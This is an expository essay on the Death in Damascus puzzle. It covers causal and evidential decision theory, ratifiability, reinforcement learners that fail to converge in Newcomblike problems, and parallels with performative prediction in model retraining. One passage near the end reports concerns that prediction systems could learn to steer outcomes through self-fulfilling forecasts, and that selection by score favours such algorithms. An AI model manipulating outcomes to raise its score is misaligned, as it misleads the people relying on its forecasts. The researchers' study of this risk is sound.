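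Unequal payoffs also shift the equilibrium. Suppose survival is worth 100 more than death, and staying has a bonus of 5 because the man could visit his mother. Harper says that deliberation would still end at ½, which is the mixture with the highest worst-case average payoff. But if x is the probability of staying, the expected utilities of staying and leaving are equal when 100(1 − x) + 5 = 100x, which gives x = 0.525. Harper himself equates expected utilities to find the equilibrium in Richter's problem. If Death is right only 99% of the time, the equilibrium probability of leaving is 0.474, the same figure that *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) gives for an asymmetric version of the problem.

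### Dicing with Death

In "Dicing with Death" (2014), Arif Ahmed offers the man a coin toss for a small fee, d. Death can't foresee the result of the toss, but otherwise knows where the man will go. Paying for the toss seems sensible because it raises his chance of survival from almost zero to ½.

A causal agent never pays for the coin toss. The toss is worth 5 − d whatever he believes about the entry, while the values of the two cities always add up to 10, so at least one city is worth 5 or more. In Soares and Levinstein's version, where life is worth $1,000 and the coin costs $1, the toss is worth $499 and the city he values more is worth at least $500.

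In a blog post also called *Dicing with death*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replies that the result depends on a second thing Death might foresee. A causal agent who deliberates ends up evenly undecided between the cities, so something has to break the tie. The table gives the average payoffs Schwarz first assigns to this agent and an evidential agent.

| What Death can foresee | Causal agent, evenly undecided | Evidential agent |
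|---|---|---|
| Neither the toss nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only the toss | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The evidential agent does better than the causal agent only if Death can foresee how the causal agent breaks the tie but not how the coin lands, as Ahmed assumes. If Death can foresee neither, the evidential agent wastes the fee, because the causal agent's tie-break is also unpredictable and is free.

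Lu doubts that any Death could meet Ahmed's condition. Death could not rely on the man's past behaviour, because the man has never met Death before. Death could simulate his reasoning, but the simulation would also end in indecision, so it would not reveal what he does next. This objection seems too quick, because Death might simulate the tie-break too. Soares and Levinstein describe the agent's internal coin as pseudo-random, meaning that she can see no pattern in it but Death knows how it will land. Similarly, the output of a computer's random number generator looks random, but anyone who knows the starting value can predict it.

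Lu also compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of shots. You can use a gadget that randomizes the direction of your kick but leaves a small scar. In the first case, the goalkeeper watches your movements before diving, so you should use the gadget to stop him from predicting your kick. In the second, he chooses a side as you walk onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks that the gadget would then leave you with a scar and no benefit, and that Death is like this second goalkeeper. But if he still saves 99% of shots taken without the gadget, players who use it will score far more often than those who don't. As with Newcomb's problem, people disagree about whether that is a reason to use it.

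Solomon defends indifference to a free coin in a different way. When the undecided man has a 50% credence that he would die in Aleppo, either Death is there and he would certainly die, or Death is in Damascus and he would certainly live. The coin would give him a 50% chance of dying in both situations, which improves the bad one exactly as much as it worsens the good one. This defense works if the man thinks both situations are possible. It is less convincing when he knows that Death has foreseen how he will break the tie, because he then knows that Death will be in whichever city he goes to without the coin.

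Schwarz gives a better answer to Ahmed's case. He argues that causal decision theory doesn't recommend indecision there either. If Death foresees the tie-break, being undecided means certain death, while choosing either city outright seems to offer an even chance of survival. But the man can't settle on either city, for the usual reason. He can't settle on the toss either, because once he is certain to use it, going straight to a city seems to offer the same chance without the fee. No choice or state of indecision is stable. Schwarz suggests that causal decision theory might give no advice here, or might need an extra rule for ranking unstable states, in which case paying for the toss would rank first.

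To test the intuition that the man should pay a dollar for the toss, Schwarz replaces the dollar with the loss of both arms. An evidential agent who valued his life enough would still choose the toss. But if he were sure he would choose it, he would have to admit that going straight to Aleppo would give him the same chance of survival and let him keep his arms. The toss therefore looks less obviously right than it does when it costs a dollar.

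Instability can also cost a causal agent money. An Alignment Forum page called *Death in Damascus* adds a $1 ticket that pays $11 if the agent survives. Before choosing a city, the agent thinks the better-looking one offers at least an even chance of survival, so it values the ticket at $5.50 or more and buys it. After choosing, the agent expects to meet Death, considers the ticket worthless and sells it back for one cent, losing 99 cents. Reconsidering until the decision is stable doesn't help because no stable decision exists. Randomizing helps if Death foresees only the probabilities, because the agent then survives half the time and makes an average profit of $4.50.

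### When indecision is punished

Skyrms's model always has an equilibrium, either a ratifiable act or a stable state of indecision. Schwarz points out in *Decision problems without equilibria* that this depends on calculating the value of indecision as the average of the options' expected utilities, weighted by the agent's inclination towards each. This average is too high if something bad happens to undecided agents in particular.

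Suppose Death is right 60% of the time about a man who chooses a city outright, but always foresees which city an undecided man will end up in. The man has a 40% chance of surviving if he chooses outright and none if he stays undecided. Neither city is ratifiable, because whichever one he chooses, he would have had a 60% chance in the other. Staying undecided is even less stable, because choosing either city outright looks better.

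One might answer that indecision is only a set of credences, with no special process that Death could predict. Schwarz therefore adds Death's sister, who kills anyone who ends up unsure of what he will do. The man then has a strong reason to settle on a city, although he can't ratify either choice. Armendt mentions a related case by Paul Weirich, in which if the man uses a mixed strategy, Death finds him wherever he is.

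Dmitri, a commenter on Schwarz's post, argues that indecision should not count as an option. If it did, the model would still have an equilibrium, with zero probability on indecision and equal probability on each city. But that equilibrium is a state of indecision, so the theory would both require and forbid indecision. Schwarz agrees that indecision isn't a further option, but thinks that a theory that offers it as a solution has to account for its drawbacks.

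Schwarz is unsure what the man should do. Perhaps every choice is irrational, or perhaps decision theory gives no answer to such problems. Either view would mean giving up the fourth premise of the argument against causal decision theory. But Schwarz wants decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent, and those instructions would be incomplete if they didn't cover the hardest problems. He is tempted to say that the man should choose either city outright. The man knows that the other city will then look better, but he also knows that if he switched, the first city would look better.

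This answer could weaken the requirement of ratifiability even in problems where some act meets it. In another of Schwarz's examples, the god Dionysos will probably foresee which of three cities you go to, even if you are undecided. If you go to Aleppo or Damascus and he has foreseen it, you have a mildly unpleasant evening, worth −1. If he expected you in the other of these two cities, nothing bad happens. Going to Homs means torture, but if Dionysos has foreseen that you will go there, he kills everyone in Aleppo and Damascus, so Homs is then worth −20 and the other two −25. Going to Homs is the only ratifiable act, but someone who goes straight to Aleppo or Damascus will probably lose only 1.

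## Learning agents in Death in Damascus

A reinforcement learning agent can face the choice in Death in Damascus thousands of times and learn from the results, whereas the man in the story meets Death once and has to reason about what Death predicted. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied how standard learning rules behave in such problems. They proved that an agent can fail to settle on any policy (a rule that gives the probability of each action).

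### Rewards that depend on the policy

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the result of an action depends only on the action and the current state of the environment. In a *Newcomblike decision process*, the next state and the reward may also depend on the agent's policy π. The process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a factor that discounts later rewards, and rules for drawing the next state and the reward, both of which take π as an input.

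Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving test car that drives carefully on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which days, so careful driving prevents accidents without slowing the car much. Once such cars are common and known to be careful, drivers may cut in front of them, which makes careful driving slower. The same manoeuvre then has a different result because the policy behind it has changed. Bell and colleagues think most real problems are only partly like this, since much of a car's environment responds to what the car does and not to its policy.

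This version of Death in Damascus has only one state. The agent goes to Damascus with probability p, and Death independently goes there with the same probability. Death therefore foresees the agent's policy but not which action the agent draws. The *action value* is the average reward for an action while the agent follows a given policy.

| The agent goes to | Reward if Death is in Damascus (probability p) | Reward if Death is in Aleppo (probability 1 − p) | Action value |
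|---|---|---|---|
| Damascus | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − p) |
| Aleppo | 10 | 0 | 10p |

The average reward of the whole policy is p × 10(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 10p, or 20p(1 − p). It is highest at p = ½, at 5 per round, and is zero if the agent always goes to the same city.

The action values have the same form as the man's expected utilities, but p is now the probability of an action rather than a credence. A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if every action it ever takes has the highest action value under that policy. As before, the less likely city has the higher value unless p is ½, so only mixing evenly is strongly ratifiable. It is also the best policy.

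### What a learner can settle on

The agent doesn't know these formulas. It keeps an estimate Q of each action's value, and after each round it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received:

new Q = old Q + learning rate × (reward − old Q).

If the learning rate is 1/n the nth time the agent takes an action, Q is the average reward from that action so far.

Bell and colleagues consider two common ways of choosing actions from these estimates. An *ε-greedy* agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with a small probability ε, the exploration rate, it tries a different one. (This ε is unrelated to sensitivity.) A *softmax* agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the action's estimate and T is the temperature. It chooses almost evenly among the actions when the temperature is high, and nearly always takes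 the one with the highest estimate when the temperature is low. Developers usually lower the exploration rate or the temperature as the agent learns.

Their first theorem is that such an agent can converge only to a strongly ratifiable policy, provided that it stops taking actions it considers inferior and that its estimates would become accurate if its policy settled. If the policy settled, the rewards for each action would come from a nearly fixed distribution, so the agent would learn the true values and abandon any action that was worse than another. The estimates do become accurate if the rewards change continuously with the policy, the learning rates are suitable and the agent tries every action infinitely often. An exploration rate of 1/t in round t is enough to meet the last condition, because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … is infinite.

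This theorem limits where learning can end, but the resulting policy may not be a good one. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box with probability p gets 10p on average from taking one box and 5 + 10p from taking both. Taking both is always worth 5 more, so the only ratifiable policy is to take both every time, for a reward of 5, whereas always taking one box would give 10. An agent that stops exploring could still end up always taking one box, because it might never find out that taking both gives more, so less exploration can lead to a higher reward.

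The loss from learning can be much larger. In another of their examples, the first action is always worth 1 more than the second, but the reward for each is reduced by 100(p − ½)², where p is the probability of choosing the first. The best policy has p = 0.505 and an average reward of about 0.5. A learner that keeps exploring can converge only to p = 1, where the reward is −24.

There can also be several ratifiable policies. Suppose the agent plays against a copy of its own policy and gets a reward of 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable. A learner might settle on always choosing b, although always choosing a gives twice the reward.

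If rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, at least one strongly ratifiable policy always exists, by the same fixed-point theorem that guarantees a stable model. Bell and colleagues think continuity is realistic because an environment that can't calculate the agent's probabilities exactly can still estimate them by sampling. Without continuity, there may be no such policy. For example, Death might wait in the city that the agent is more likely to choose, and in Damascus if both are equally likely. Then Aleppo is the only good choice if the agent's probability of choosing Damascus is at least ½, and Damascus is the only good choice otherwise.

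### An ε-greedy agent keeps switching cities

In the original problem, an ε-greedy agent that explores forever can't converge to any policy. The only policy it could converge to is an even mix of the two cities, but with an exploration rate of 1%, for instance, at every step it goes to one city with probability 0.99 and to the other with probability 0.01. As the exploration rate falls, its policy moves further from an even mix.

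The agent mostly goes to Damascus until poor results there lower its estimate for Damascus below its estimate for Aleppo. It then mostly goes to Aleppo, Death follows, and the order of the estimates reverses again. If the estimates are averages of all past rewards, the city that the agent has visited more often has the lower average, so the agent tends to choose the other one. In the long run, its visits should divide about evenly between the cities.

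The agent's visit counts look like those of the best policy, but its average reward is about 0.2 instead of 5. Death responds to the policy in each round, and that policy is almost deterministic. With an exploration rate of 1%, the agent survives only when exactly one of the two draws goes to the unlikely city, which happens in about 2% of rounds.

Bell and colleagues prove three theorems about which long-run frequencies are possible if the frequencies converge. The theorems apply to problems with one state and agents whose policies become almost deterministic.

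1. All actions that keep a positive share of rounds must give the same reward when the agent takes them all the time. The agent takes each of these actions almost entirely in periods when it is the favourite, so its estimate approaches this reward, and the agent would drop any action with a lower estimate.
2. If several actions keep a positive share, then while the agent favours any one of them, some other action must be at least as good. Otherwise the agent could stay with its favourite forever.
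3. An action that the agent keeps trying can still have a share of zero, but only if it looks no better than the usual actions in at least one of the periods when the agent favours them, or if it becomes worse than them once the agent takes it all the time. This assumes that nearly all exploration happens while the agent favours one of its usual actions.

In the original problem, if the agent always goes to one city, that city gives 0 and the other gives 10. The first two theorems therefore allow the agent to divide its time between the two cities.

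These theorems are more informative in the asymmetric version, where the agent gets 5 instead of 0 if it meets Death in Aleppo. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability a, the expected reward is 10 − 5a in Aleppo and 10a in Damascus. These are equal at a = 2/3, which is the only ratifiable policy and also the best, with an average reward of 6.67. Always going to Aleppo earns 5, and always going to Damascus earns 0. These two rewards differ, so by the first theorem the ε-greedy agent can't keep visiting both cities with positive frequency. The third theorem rules out going to Damascus nearly all the time, because Aleppo would look better whenever the agent tried it and would stay better afterwards. So if the frequencies converge, the agent must go to Aleppo in almost every round and get only about 5.

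The agent still switches now and then. While it favours Aleppo, a rare visit to Damascus usually earns 10. When the average reward for Damascus rises above the average for Aleppo, the agent switches to Damascus, Death follows, and rewards of 0 bring the Damascus average back down to about 5. Each exploratory visit that earns 10 therefore leads to roughly one more visit that earns 0. As exploration becomes rarer, the share of rounds taken up by both kinds of visit approaches zero.

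### Softmax agents and the speed of cooling

A softmax agent can represent an uneven mix, such as going to Aleppo with probability 2/3, if its estimate for Aleppo exceeds its estimate for Damascus by T times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69T, where T is the temperature. This gap shrinks in proportion to T, so small errors matter more at low temperatures. If the estimate for Aleppo is 0.01 too high, the probability of going there barely changes at T = 1 but rises from 67% to 84% at T = 0.01.

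Bell and colleagues tested this in the asymmetric problem, because a softmax agent at a high temperature mixes evenly whether or not it has learned anything. They set the temperature in round n to n^(−c), so a larger c means faster cooling. After 5,000 rounds, the temperature is about 0.08 for c = 0.3 and 0.014 for c = 0.5. They counted a run as converged if its estimate for Aleppo after those 5,000 rounds was at least 5.5, which is between the 5 from always going to Aleppo and the 6.67 from the best mix.

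Bell and colleagues ran 20,000 simulations for each multiple of 0.025, and 510,000 for each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55. The agent converged reliably when cooling was slow enough, and less often when it was faster. The curve has a kink at c = 0.5, which appeared consistently in graphs of this kind, but they do not explain it. They also observed the convergence only in experiments and offer no theorem that guarantees it.

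Fast cooling may fail simply because it ends exploration too soon. If the agent has a few bad results in Damascus early on, a low temperature can make it stop going there before it discovers that Damascus yields 10 for an agent that usually chooses Aleppo.

### The Repellor Problem

Bell and colleagues constructed the *Repellor Problem* to show that slow cooling is not always enough. It has three actions, arranged in a circle so that each has a next one. As long as some action has a probability of ¼ or less, the average reward for each action is just the probability of the next one. When all three probabilities are above ¼, each action also gets a bonus:

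4 × 13³ × its own probability × (π₁ − ¼)(π₂ − ¼)(π₃ − ¼),

where π₁, π₂ and π₃ are the probabilities of the three actions.

The only ratifiable policy is to choose all three equally often. At that point the bonus is about 5.1 times an action's own probability, so choosing an action more often makes it more valuable. For example, with probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the action values are about 2.05, 2.00 and 2.01. The agent learns that the first action is best and chooses it even more. In Death in Damascus, by contrast, going to a city more often makes it worse, which helps a softmax agent return to the even mix.

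Under the theorem's conditions, the agent's policy has probability 1 of never converging. The agent must try each of the three actions infinitely often and use the same learning rate for all of them. Differences between the policy's probabilities must also become arbitrarily large compared with the differences between the estimates that cause them, as they do for a softmax agent whose temperature falls to zero. The rewards must be random, so that the estimates never tie exactly.

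The first theorem rules out every limit except the even mix. To rule out the even mix too, Bell and colleagues add up the differences between the three estimates, which would have to shrink to zero if the agent settled on the even mix. The bonus is large enough that, close to the even mix, this total is expected to grow in each round. Random rewards also keep changing the total, so it can't stay at zero by luck.

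The even mix is also the best policy here, with an average reward of about 2.03. If any action's probability is ¼ or less, the average reward is at most ⅓. Softmax learning therefore moves away from a stable policy that has at least six times the average reward of any policy outside the bonus region.

### Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors

The Repellor Problem is artificial, but a similar failure seems to occur in a simple game. In *loss-averse rock-paper-scissors*, the opponent draws its move from the same policy as the agent. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The only ratifiable policy is to play all three moves equally often. If the agent mostly plays rock, so does the opponent, which makes paper the best move. After the agent switches to paper, scissors becomes best, and then rock again.

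Bell and colleagues conjecture that softmax agents with slow cooling don't converge in this game. They support this with five simulated runs in which the temperature in round t was 1/log t. They also believe that an ε-greedy agent can't even converge to fixed long-run frequencies. In five runs with an exploration rate of 0.01, the agent kept switching moves and stayed with each one longer than the last. They have not proved either claim, and their theorems on frequencies aren't enough to do so, because they only exclude some limits. Playing any one move all the time gives a reward of 0 and makes another move better, so all three moves could keep a positive share.

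Failing to converge helps the agent in this game. The agent and its opponent are equally likely to win, so the agent loses an average of 4.5 in each decisive round. If it mixes evenly, two thirds of the rounds are decisive and it averages −3, the worst result of any policy. Always playing the same move draws every time, but it is not ratifiable. An ε-greedy agent with an exploration rate of 0.01 almost always draws, whichever move it currently favours, and averages about −0.09. By contrast, an agent with the same exploration rate in Death in Damascus loses nearly all of the reward that mixing evenly would bring.

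### The parallel with fictitious play

Game theorists have studied a similar learning rule, *fictitious play*, since 1951. In each round, every player chooses the best reply to how often the others have played each move so far. If the players' policies converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium, much as Bell and colleagues' agents can converge only to ratifiable policies. When an agent plays a symmetric game against its own policy, that policy is strongly ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use it.

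Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer showed in 1995 that the outcome of a continuous-time version of fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors depends on whether a loss outweighs a win, a result Viossat restates in *Game dynamics and Nash equilibria* (2012). If a loss does not outweigh a win, the frequencies converge to the even mix. If it does, as in the loss-averse game, they approach a triangle around the even mix from any other starting point and circle it forever.

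When losses are ten times as large as wins, the move frequencies at each corner of this triangle are in the ratio 1 to 10 to 100, so the share of rock swings between about 1% and 90%. To get from one corner to the next, the player repeats a single move until the shares of the other two fall to a tenth of what they were. By then the whole history is ten times as long, so each run of a single move is about ten times as long as the previous one.

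This fits the lengthening periods in Bell and colleagues' simulations but doesn't prove their conjecture. A fictitious player works out how each move would have done against the opponent's whole history, whereas a value learner averages only the rewards it received when it made that move, mostly during periods when it favoured the move.

In 1964, Lloyd Shapley found the first game in which fictitious play fails to converge. *On the convergence of fictitious play algorithm in repeated games* (2024) gives a simple version in which two players each choose a number from 1 to 3. The first gets a point for matching the second, and the second gets a point for being one step ahead of the first, with 1 counting as one step ahead of 3. From (1, 1), the second player moves to 2, the first follows, the second moves to 3, and so on, until they have played six combinations and return to (1, 1). The only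 equilibrium is for both to choose all three numbers equally often.

Even the average over a long history may not settle. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, simulated a game from Shapley's family with different payoffs. After 100,000 rounds, the first player had chosen its three moves 31%, 60% and 9% of the time. After a million rounds, the shares were 39%, 6% and 55%. The outcome depended on the starting point. Of 100,000 chosen at random, 33,403 led to a near-equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than 0.0001 by switching.

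Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) explain in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* that when two players follow a stable cycle of four combinations of moves, their average play converges to an equilibrium. On longer cycles, their average play does not converge to one if the game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their moves. Death in Damascus, treated as a game between the man and Death, has a cycle of four. Both start in Damascus, the man leaves for Aleppo, Death follows, the man returns, and Death follows him back. The man's average play therefore approaches the even mix, whereas Shapley's players go through six combinations and their averages keep moving.

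Gradual updating doesn't remove such cycles. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a cycle is stable under the continuous version of fictitious play exactly when it is stable under the *replicator dynamic*, which shifts probability smoothly towards moves with above-average payoffs. This makes the conjecture about softmax agents more plausible, although their learning rule differs from both of these.

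### Agents that compare policies

All these agents assign values to actions, and an action's value changes when the policy does. An agent could instead assign values to whole policies. If it could choose between always going to Damascus, always going to Aleppo and tossing a fair coin, it would find that they bring 0, 0 and 5, and learn to use the coin. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners converge to the best policy they consider. They also suggest training a model to predict the reward of any policy, but leave open whether this is practical.

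In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compares policies. *Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of decisions for agents that can't describe their environment exactly. An infra-Bayesian agent may keep a set of possible environments without assigning them probabilities, and it chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. If one option succeeds with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, it chooses the second because its lowest possible probability of success is higher.

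Aryal and colleagues report that this agent behaves optimally in Death in Damascus and in the asymmetric version, but they give no figures. They give more detail about a test on Newcomb's problem, with payoffs of $10 and $1 instead of $1 million and $1,000. The agent took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when it was lower, which is the best policy in each case.

These results provide little evidence about learning, because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the complete reward table and the predictor's accuracy. The agent only had to calculate the average reward for each policy on a list, including mixed policies, and choose the policy with the highest average. Worst-case reasoning probably contributed nothing, since the agent had no uncertainty about its environment. Any agent that compared policies using the same information would have found the same answers.

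Other work has extended the theory without testing Death in Damascus. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) generalizes Newcomblike decision processes to environments that can simulate the agent in hypothetical histories, such as one in which every past reward was zero. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gives a sufficient condition for an infra-Bayesian agent to make near-optimal decisions when it repeatedly faces a Newcombian problem. It discusses several versions of Newcomb's problem and two related puzzles, but not Death in Damascus. No published experiment appears to have required an infra-Bayesian agent to learn from experience how Death responds.

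## How far the two problems match

Retraining has the same form as Death in Damascus if the deployed model corresponds to the city the man currently favours, and the resulting data to where he then expects Death to be. The developer looks for the best model on those data, and the man looks for the better city given that expectation. Deploying the new model then changes the data, just as favouring the new city changes the man's expectation.

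| Retraining | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|
| Deployed model θ | City the man currently favours |
| Data from D(θ) | Where Death probably is, given that he favours it |
| Refitting on the current data | Choosing the better city with Death's location held fixed |
| Stable point | Ratifiable choice |
| Bridge forecasts of 0, 1, 0, 1 | Favouring Damascus, Aleppo, Damascus, Aleppo |
| Performative optimum | The choice an evidential agent would make |

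In *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Skyrms (1990) informally defines a ratifiable act as one that is "optimal if chosen". A stable point is likewise a model that fits best once the developer has deployed it.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) connects the two ideas directly. It studies an expert who reports a probability p and is scored for accuracy. If the report had no influence, the expert would get the best expected score by reporting its real belief. But the report may change the outcome, so the paper uses f(p) for the probability the expert would assign to the outcome after reporting p.

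Prediction that affects its own outcome can be described as a game between two players. One chooses a prediction p to get the best score if the true probability is q, and the other chooses q to match f(p), the probability that results from predicting p. If both choose at the same time, they are in equilibrium exactly when p = f(p), which makes p a stable point. If the player choosing p moves first and the other responds, the best p is the performative optimum.

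An agent that follows causal decision theory could end up in the simultaneous version if it believes that its report has no causal effect on f(p), just as the man's choice has no effect on Death's appointment book. Oesterheld and colleagues note that its only ratifiable reports would then be stable points, whereas an evidential agent would report the performative optimum. Treutlein and Hudson made the same comparison in an earlier post.

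The other rows follow from the definitions, but no published work seems to compare the bridge's cycle with the man's changes of mind. Bell and colleagues do not cite performative prediction, and neither of Farina and Perdomo's papers cites the literature on ratifiability.

The row about the cycle is also only approximate. The man's deliberation has an equilibrium at a credence of ½, but no forecast for the bridge is stable. The smooth version of the bridge, where the probability of a jam is 1 − θ, is a closer match because retraining there, like deliberation, settles at ½ if the steps are small enough. The original bridge is more like the case in *Dicing with death* where Death foresees how the man's indecision will end, since that case has no equilibrium either.

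### Deployment causes the data

The man's choice is evidence of where Death is but doesn't cause Death to be there, whereas a published forecast causes drivers to change their routes. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), a problem is Newcomblike when an action provides evidence about the world beyond its causal effect. By this definition the bridge problem isn't Newcomblike, because a forecast is evidence about traffic only through its effect on traffic.

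A causal decision maker who knew how drivers respond to forecasts would compare forecasts by their performative risk. It would publish ½ every day, with a loss of ¼, and never cycle. An evidential agent would do the same, so the bridge example, unlike Death in Damascus, doesn't separate causal from evidential decision theory.

Retraining therefore resembles causal advice only because the developer ignores the model's effect on the data. The developer acts like a causal agent who wrongly believes that drivers have already chosen their routes when the forecast comes out. In the game, the developer moves first but retrains as if both players moved at once.

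The belief would be true if the story were changed slightly, so that drivers had a copy of the app's model, worked out tomorrow's forecast themselves and chose their routes before the app published it. Publishing would then be evidence about traffic but have no effect on it. A causal agent that expected to publish a low forecast would see a reason to publish a high one, and vice versa. An evidential agent would still publish ½. This version of the story is a true counterpart of Death in Damascus and, unlike ordinary deployment, meets the assumption about f(p) under which Oesterheld and colleagues draw their comparison.

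The difference also affects what a learning agent would do. Suppose an ε-greedy agent chooses among forecasts of 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 and keeps an average loss for each. On the bridge, a given forecast always has the same loss, whatever the agent usually publishes. The agent will learn that ½ has a loss of 0.25 and its neighbours 0.36, and it will settle on ½ apart from occasional exploration. In Death in Damascus, the same kind of agent keeps switching because each city's value changes with the policy. Oesterheld and colleagues point out more generally that a learner which estimates a score for each prediction and picks the highest will find the performative optimum.

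Ignoring one's own effect can be reasonable. A developer may know that the model affects the data but not how. Accuracy can be another reason to ignore the effect. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the report with the best expected score is almost never a stable point, so an expert who takes its influence into account will usually misreport its beliefs. They also simulated 948 random ways in which a report might influence five possible outcomes. On average, the best-scoring report was a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the probabilities it brought about and 0.15 from the stable report.

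According to Treutlein and Hudson, an AI system whose only task is to make predictions may never learn to change outcomes through them if developers train it on historical data, which it can't influence. They think such a system would be safer than one that does learn this, because it would report what it believes and would not choose among self-fulfilling predictions to serve a goal. But Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a developer who tried many learning algorithms and kept the one with the best total score over a long run would favour algorithms that exploit their influence on outcomes.

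### Losses in every round

The man can change his mind a hundred times before he sets out and lose only time. He then goes to one city and either lives or dies. A developer who retrains the bridge model a hundred times deploys a hundred models, for a total loss of 100. Publishing ½ every time would have given a total loss of 25.

Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, calls causal decision theory unstable because its advice changes as you make up your mind. This objection is to the advice itself, and it would apply even if someone stopped the man after one round of thought. The objection to retraining is that the developer follows each piece of advice and suffers the consequences.

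The man and the developer also learn about the reversal in different ways. The man can work out from the start that he will regret his choice, but only because he already knows that Death predicts him well. The developer needs no theory of how drivers behave and will see from the next batch of records that the last forecast was wrong, but may need several rounds to notice a pattern.

A developer with an accurate simulation of drivers could run the retraining loop on a computer and deploy nothing until it settled. Retraining would then be a kind of deliberation. Oesterheld and colleagues likewise see no strict divide between an agent that revises a prediction in its head and a training process that revises a model on real outcomes. But the developer could also use the simulation to calculate the performative optimum, and so would have little reason to simulate retraining unless they preferred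 a forecast that comes true to one with the lowest loss.

This objection applies less to the learning agents that Bell and colleagues studied. An ε-greedy agent that keeps switching cities incurs losses from its reversals, as the developer does. It also treats the value of each city as fixed, although its own policy keeps changing that value. Retraining is therefore more like this agent's behaviour than like the deliberation of the man in the story.

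### Draws that others can see

A mixture of models and a mixed act are both random choices, but they differ in whether the other party sees the outcome. People react to the model the developer has drawn from the mixture, whereas Death in Harper's solution foresees only the probabilities. A calculation with two cities shows how much this difference matters.

Meeting Death has a loss of 1, and escaping has a loss of 0. In the table, the mixture and the best fixed alternative face the same sequence of Death's locations.

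| What Death reacts to | What the man does | Average loss | Best fixed alternative | Stability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city drawn | Draws a city with even odds | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The odds, which Death copies in a separate draw | Draws a city with even odds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The odds, going to the likelier city | Always uses even odds | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The odds, going to the likelier city | Uses odds of 49% or 51% for Damascus, equally often | 0.51 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

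In the first row, Death sees the result of the man's draw and follows him, so the man always loses. If the odds are even, the pooled record shows Death in each city half the time, and a man who had always gone to Damascus would have met him only half as often. If the man draws Damascus with probability q, always going to the better city would have reduced his loss rate to the smaller of q and 1 − q. The gap between the two loss rates is therefore ½ at even odds and larger otherwise, so no mixture of the two cities is even nearly stable.

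In the second row, as in Bell and colleagues' version, Death knows how likely the man is to go to each city but picks his own city by a separate random draw. If the man is equally likely to go to either city, he escapes half the time. Neither city would give him a better chance than the other, so the even mix is exactly stable.

In the last two rows, each probability p of going to Damascus counts as a separate model. Death sees p and goes to the likelier city, or to Damascus if p is ½, but he doesn't see where the man's coin sends him. Always using p = ½ is unstable, because Death is then always in Damascus and the man should go to Aleppo. If the man alternates at random between p = 0.49 and p = 0.51, Death is in each city half the time. The man then meets Death with probability 0.51, compared with 0.5 for any fixed p if Death's choices stayed the same. The man can make this gap as small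 as he likes by moving the two values of p closer to ½, but he can't make it zero.

This last arrangement is mathematically the same as an example that Farina and Perdomo use to show that exact stability may be impossible to achieve. In their example, each model is a number θ from −1 to 1, the data value z is the sign of θ (with 0 counted as positive), and the loss is 1 + zθ. Substituting θ = 2p − 1 makes the loss twice the probability of meeting Death. They present the example abstractly, without mentioning Damascus.

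The man in the last row makes two draws. The hidden coin gives him his chance of survival, since he would escape half the time even if he always used p = ½. The visible choice between 0.49 and 0.51 slightly lowers that chance, but it means the pooled record gives no reason to prefer a fixed city. A mixture of models in performative prediction offers only this second benefit.

Once the man knows which p he has drawn, he has a reason to change it. If p is 0.51, Death is in Damascus and he should go to Aleppo. When the draw is fully hidden, as in the second row, he has no such reason even after the coin has landed, because he still thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city.

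Oesterheld and colleagues' definition of regret shows the same difference. They compare a forecaster with an expert who knows each forecast before predicting the outcome, and can therefore always predict f(p). Farina and Perdomo compare the forecaster only with one fixed model. On the bridge, the expert would be right every day, while any forecaster would be off by at least ½ and so trail the expert by at least ¼ in squared loss. A coin toss between forecasts of 49% and 51% is nearly stable by Farina and Perdomo's standard, but it can never have low regret by Oesterheld and colleagues' stricter standard.

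A developer can sometimes make a visible draw behave like a hidden one. If the app drew a forecast separately for each driver, about half would see 49% and take the bridge, and the rest would see 51% and avoid it. Traffic would depend on the odds and hardly at all on any single draw. If, with half its usual traffic, the bridge would jam on half of all days, both forecasts are almost correct. Separate draws would not help with Wisconsin's dropout model in the same way, because each student's outcome depends on that student's own prediction.

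### Models that can't be averaged

In Farina and Perdomo's proof, the answer to a critic who picks alternative models at random is to deploy the average of those models. No average exists if the only models are Damascus and Aleppo, but if every probability p is a model, the average is p = ½. In the two-city problem, making averages available means giving the man a coin whose result Death can't see. The bridge problem needs no hidden coin, because the app can publish a forecast of ½ like any other number.

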